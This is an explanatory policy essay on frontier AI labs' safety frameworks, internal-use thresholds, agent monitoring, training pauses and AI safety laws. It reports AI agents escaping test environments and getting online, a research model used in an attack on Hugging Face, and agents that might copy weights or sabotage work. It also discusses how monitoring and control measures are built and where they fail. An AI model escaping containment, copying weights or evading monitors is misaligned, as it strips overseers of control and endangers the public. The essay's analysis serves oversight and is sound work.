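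The main argument against open release is that nobody can reverse it. Transformer cites Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that was found to be able to produce child sexual abuse material only after it had been released. Its distributors later withdrew it, but copies stayed in circulation. Transformer also acknowledges that DeepSeek's earlier V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, and that there were few concrete examples of serious harm from the company's models. That was a reason to publish V3.2, but it is weak evidence that a frontier model would be safe to release.

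Whether the benefits of publishing a model outweigh the harms depends on the type of risk. In cybersecurity they may sometimes do so, because defenders can use a hacking model to repair software before attackers reach it. With biological weapons, a published model could help someone start an outbreak much faster than anyone could produce and distribute a vaccine. Developers should therefore require a larger margin for biology, and DeepSeek's separate tiers for each risk area would let it do so.

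### Thresholds for internal use

DeepSeek's policy covers open weights and its hosted services, but not internal use. A policy based on release can fail to cover a company's most dangerous model, because staff usually use a model before customers do. OpenAI had no plans to release the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so a rule requiring safeguards before release would not have applied to it.

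Some thresholds at other companies apply earlier. OpenAI's apply before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, and during development of one rated Critical. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research. Anthropic's research threshold is also directly relevant to internal use, because a model can speed up the company's research even if it has no customers. Its separate threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings could also apply if staff rely on a model for work it might sabotage.

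These thresholds address what a model might do on its own more than what an employee might ask it to do. A rough calculation supports this emphasis, as does the fact that a company knows who its employees are. If staff made one serious attempt to cause a catastrophe every ten years, using an unfiltered model that added 0.01 to the chance of success, the model would add an expected 0.001 catastrophes a year, a tenth of the tolerance in the worked example.

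Use "inside the company" can involve many people. Anthropic's accidental exemption from its biology filters, for instance, covered outside contractors. A company that exempts internal traffic from its filters needs to count everyone the exemption covers, including people hired and vetted by other firms.

The number of users is also a poor measure of how much a model does. Ten researchers who each run a thousand agents may generate millions of actions a day. A threshold for "large-scale" internal use would be more useful if it were based on the number of actions and the systems the agents can reach.

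### Monitoring employees and models together

Inside a company, the same monitoring can act as both a deployment safeguard and containment. If an agent starts copying model weights to an unfamiliar server, an employee may have told it to, an intruder may be using the employee's login, or the agent may have acted on its own to finish a task. An alarm on the copying works in all three cases. To find out which one occurred, investigators need a record of who started the task, what instructions the agent received and what it did.

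Anthropic's plan to log all critical AI development work would create such a record. Central logs could also help staff connect separate warnings, which OpenAI's staff failed to do before the Hugging Face attack. But a log only helps after an incident unless a person or system can act on it quickly.

A company can instead check each action before allowing it, but this soon takes a lot of staff time. Suppose its agents take 10 million actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000. Reviewing the resulting 1,000 false alarms at five minutes each would take more than ten people working full-time. Agents would also sit idle overnight waiting for approval.

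It makes more sense to hold for review only actions that are hard to undo or that weaken other safeguards, such as moving weights, deleting logs or turning off a filter. The rest can go ahead and be reviewed later. If Anthropic had required a second person to approve any setting that disabled its biology classifiers, that person might have noticed that the setting also covered contractors.

Monitoring also depends on how much of a model's behaviour the monitor can interpret. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that recent frontier models are harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Developers therefore have more reason to limit what internal agents can access, since an agent without permission to read the weights can't copy them directly, even if a monitor can't follow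 its reasoning.

Outsiders can test a public model through an account, or an open-weight model by downloading it, but they cannot test a company's internal monitoring without an invitation. A company could invite an outside team to plant harmless imitations of sabotage among its AI agents' ordinary work to see whether the monitoring catches them, then publish the results.

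## What happens when the required safeguard is not ready

A model can reach a threshold before its developer has finished the required safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both faced this problem in 2026 and delayed some of their work.

In the worked example, the model that adds 0.01 to each attempt's chance of success needs safeguards that stop 98% of attempts. Suppose its developer has only a filter that stops 90%.

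A framework could require the developer to withhold the model until a better filter is ready, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. It could allow a release to fewer people. If vetting cut the number of serious attempts from 50 to 10, the 90% filter would be just good enough. It could allow a stopgap, usually a cruder filter that also blocks a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic did this in June when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. It could require the developer to halt training. Or it could let the developer release the model anyway if the developer explains why it accepts the risk.

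The sensible response depends on which safeguard is missing. If a thief could copy the weights from the company's servers, or a research model could break out of its test environment, the developer may have to stop training, or not start, because withholding release wouldn't prevent either. But halting training is excessive when the problem is a weak filter and the developer could finish the model without releasing it.

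### Who decides and who can overrule

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on the safeguards. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected breaches.

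The framework also calls for the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. This wording discourages needless delays, but anyone who opposes a full halt can also cite it to argue for a smaller measure.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide in most cases. At OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, employees or board members make the final decision. An outsider can overrule them only if a law allows it.

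### Anthropic's February 2026 change

Anthropic's 2023 policy made training and release depend on adequate safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. Later versions said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says the company "dialed back" its agreement to pause in February 2026. Version 3.0 separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry and made some commitments depend on competitors. For instance, Anthropic would delay development to meet the higher standard if it had a significant lead, but not if its rivals were level with it.

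Developers face a collective-action problem when a required safeguard is not ready. Every developer might prefer that all of them wait for better safeguards, but one that waits alone loses customers, staff and influence while the others carry on. The least careful companies then determine how fast the industry moves, and the public may be no safer.

Roger Dearnaley gives illustrative numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He argues that if advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well when one company builds it quickly, and a 60% chance when a rival does, stopping alone is a bad bet for that company.

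These numbers are a reason not to drop out of the race, but they don't rule out every delay. Suppose a short delay raised the company's own chance of success from 80% to 82% and carried a 5% risk of losing the lead to the rival. The overall chance would be 0.95 × 82% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 81%, slightly better than the 80% without a delay. Any company that believes it is the careful one can make the same argument, and several may believe this at once.

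Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the company can improve the industry by staying at the front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy good safety practices because job candidates and customers ask for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence. He considers Anthropic's safety practices still far from adequate, so he doesn't think their influence on rivals makes up for drawing them into that race.

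The February change made Anthropic's policy more honest in one respect, since a company shouldn't make a promise it expects to break under pressure. It also let Anthropic describe the safeguards it thinks dangerous models need without pretending it could provide them alone. But under the old policy, staff and outsiders could simply ask whether the safeguards were ready and, if not, why training was continuing. Now they also have to judge who is ahead and by how much, and Anthropic knows far more about that than they do.

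### Marginal risk

Several frameworks allow a developer to consider the risk that other companies have already created. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must also judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. Anthropic's policy also has a marginal-risk clause, which the company needs its board's approval to use.

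In the worked example, suppose a rival has released an unguarded model that adds 0.008 to each attempt's chance of success. A new model that adds 0.01 would give attackers only 0.002 more than the rival's model does. Its developer could keep the additional risk within the tolerance with safeguards that stop 90% of attempts instead of 98%. But the public would still face an expected 0.4 catastrophes a year from the rival's model, which is 40 times the tolerance. A developer can therefore apply a marginal-risk clause correctly to one release while the total risk is far too high.

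The marginal risk argument also applies only to harms that an attacker could cause with another model instead. Someone turned away by OpenAI can use the rival's model. But if an OpenAI research model breaks into a hospital's computers, the damage is no smaller because another company's model is badly guarded. The argument therefore supports relaxing filters much more strongly than it supports relaxing the containment of running models.

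A rival's safeguards are also hard to confirm. Outsiders can test its filters, as FAR.AI did, but they can't see how well the company protects its weights or monitors its staff.

### OpenAI's slowdown, August to October

OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber abilities until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level. OpenAI paused the internal Astra activities that did not meet its new security controls on 7 August, when it could not rule out such abilities in the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this slowdown as required by the framework.

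OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but on 1 September it described the pause as following the Hugging Face incident. The Critical threshold can explain only part of the pause, because models other than Astra were also paused.

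The training pause was mainly about containment and monitoring. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to its more secure environments first. It also wanted more evidence that the models were aligned before it resumed its largest planned training run. That run restarted on 28 August, but some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September.

OpenAI also strengthened its deployment safeguards for Astra's release. Based on tests run after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public service in July would have prevented it. If so, the company already had some of the protection it needed but had not applied it to its research models.

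The new containment failed within weeks, when the agent got online on 20 September. OpenAI then paused training again, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. This time it was responding to an incident rather than a new capability rating. By 23 October, OpenAI was describing how it was resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

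### Anthropic's delay announced on 30 November

News reports disagree about what Anthropic delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) opens by describing a six-week delay to the model's public release. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Associated Press, ABC News, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) report a delay to training.

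Amodei describes several separate decisions by Anthropic. The company postponed the pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, primarily to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. In another passage, which Johnson quotes, Amodei writes that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models required. It had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Amodei doesn't give a length for the pause in releases.

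None of these passages mentions a written threshold. Anthropic had announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for accelerated research, but its policy recommends the strictest safeguards for that level without committing the company to them. Its written minimum for classifiers can't explain the pause in releases either, because it only requires them to be as robust as Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic seems to have held itself to a higher standard than it had put in writing.

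| Decision in 2026 | Did a written threshold require it? | What was lacking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some Astra work, 7 August | Yes, though OpenAI did not halt all of it | Containment of the running model, monitoring |
| OpenAI pauses wider training for two weeks, and its largest run until 28 August | Only in part | Containment, monitoring, evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September | No, it followed an escape | Containment of the running model |
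| Anthropic postpones pretraining, November to January | None named | Security of the weights, alignment |
| Anthropic pauses general releases | None named | Misuse classifiers, a deployment safeguard |
| Anthropic limits internal use of a model | None named | Monitoring and controls |

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. At the pace Kinniment and colleagues estimate, the length of software tasks that models can complete grows by about 30% in six weeks, so a company that delays loses significant ground if its competitors keep going. Amodei says he will extend the delay if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

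Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. A published training schedule from before the decision would have answered this. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though the delay may not have been the reason.

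OpenAI halted only some of its work, even though it had a written clause that called for a halt. Anthropic delayed both training and releases, even though nine months earlier it had weakened its promise to pause. A clause was therefore neither enough to stop all work nor necessary for a delay. But outsiders can compare OpenAI's conduct with its clause, while they can compare Anthropic's decision only with Amodei's account of it.

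### What the law adds

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. According to Lawfare, the main provisions of this law and New York's RAISE Act apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The California framework must explain how the developer reduces catastrophic risks, and how it reviews whether those measures are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders, and how it addresses the risk that a model used internally could get around human oversight.

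The law sets no minimum strength for filters or for weight security. A developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company whose safeguards are late could therefore weaken its promise openly instead of breaking it. This is still better than doing so quietly, because customers, journalists and legislators can respond.

New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In later amendments, the governor and legislators removed this ban, the provision that would have most directly stopped a developer from releasing a model without adequate safeguards.

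The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to a general duty to stop. A developer that signs it agrees to go ahead with a model only if it judges the model's systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. The developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

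| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | AI Act duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Deployment safeguards | Developer describes its measures and reviews whether they are adequate | Much the same as California | Must be appropriate to the risk and withstand attempts to get around them |
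| Weight security | Developer describes how it secures unreleased weights | Much the same as California | Developer sets a security goal that covers at least outside non-state attackers and insiders |
| If the safeguard is not ready | Developer must follow its own framework | Developer must follow its own framework | No going ahead unless the risk is acceptable |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

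A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that California's law fully covers, or less than a day's sales. A developer that expected to lose more than $1 million by delaying a model for a day would have little financial reason to comply, unless it feared fines for repeated violations or bad publicity. Europe's fines are large enough to affect that decision.

Enforcement has barely begun. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models only four months ago, and California's suit against OpenAI over escapes from test environments is weeks old. That suit concerns the containment of running models, so even a clear ruling might reveal little about how courts would judge a weak filter.

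### Why a breach is hard to prove

The "trust but verify" approach that the Carnegie report describes works only if public bodies can prove a breach. They must first establish what the company promised, and the vague wording of many frameworks makes this difficult.

With Astra, for example, a critic could argue that OpenAI's framework called for a halt on 7 August and that the company let some work on the model continue. OpenAI could reply that it hadn't yet rated Astra as Critical, and that the controls it announced that day were the specification the framework required. The framework doesn't settle this because it doesn't define what counts as specifying a standard or who has to approve one. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. It did not do so, but it is unclear whether that statement was a commitment.

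A framework that promised particular controls would be much easier for a public body to enforce, because a breach would be easier to prove. If a company promises to run a classifier on all its traffic, an investigator can check the logs for traffic that bypassed it. If it promises to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, the investigator needs experts to testify about how much risk remained, and the company can hire experts who disagree. However, lists of controls may be poor guides to safety for future models, as Anthropic argues.

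The company also holds most of the evidence. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what Amodei calls "employee-like access" to its models. Evaluators with this access could notice a missing safeguard while there is still time to act. They would be more useful to a regulator if the law protected their right to report what they find, because a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can also set conditions on what they disclose.

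### Discretion or binding rules

Companies need some discretion because thresholds don't cover every reason to pause. Neither OpenAI's second pause nor Anthropic's postponed training depended on a new capability rating, so a developer that stopped only when a written rule required it would have continued. A rigid halt could also stop useful work, such as the alignment research that OpenAI moved to its new environments first. If crossing a threshold automatically shut down a company's main project, its staff would have a strong incentive not to look hard for evidence that the model had crossed it.

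But a company with full discretion is most likely to misuse it when a delay would hurt the company most. The collective-action argument Anthropic gave for dropping its unilateral promise is also a good argument for a law, because a rule that binds every competitor removes most of the disadvantage of waiting. Amodei now wants legislation that would block the training or deployment of models past certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". He prefers this to a limit on computing power for AI research, since a company could end its own pause by building better safeguards. He suggests that a federal centre could decide when a pause is warranted. He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm their carelessness causes. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have also called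 for shared safety standards, according to Lotz.

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. But a six-week delay is only about a tenth to a quarter of the lead he describes. The United States could delay several times by that much and stay ahead, though an open-ended delay would put its lead at risk unless China accepted similar limits.

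The law could define the point at which large-scale training or general release must stop, and require someone outside the company to agree before it resumes. It could leave other decisions, such as the choice of filters and containment, to the developer, who could continue small experiments and safety research in the meantime. The outside reviewer would need enough skilled staff to answer within days, because a slow review would penalise companies whose safeguards were already good enough.
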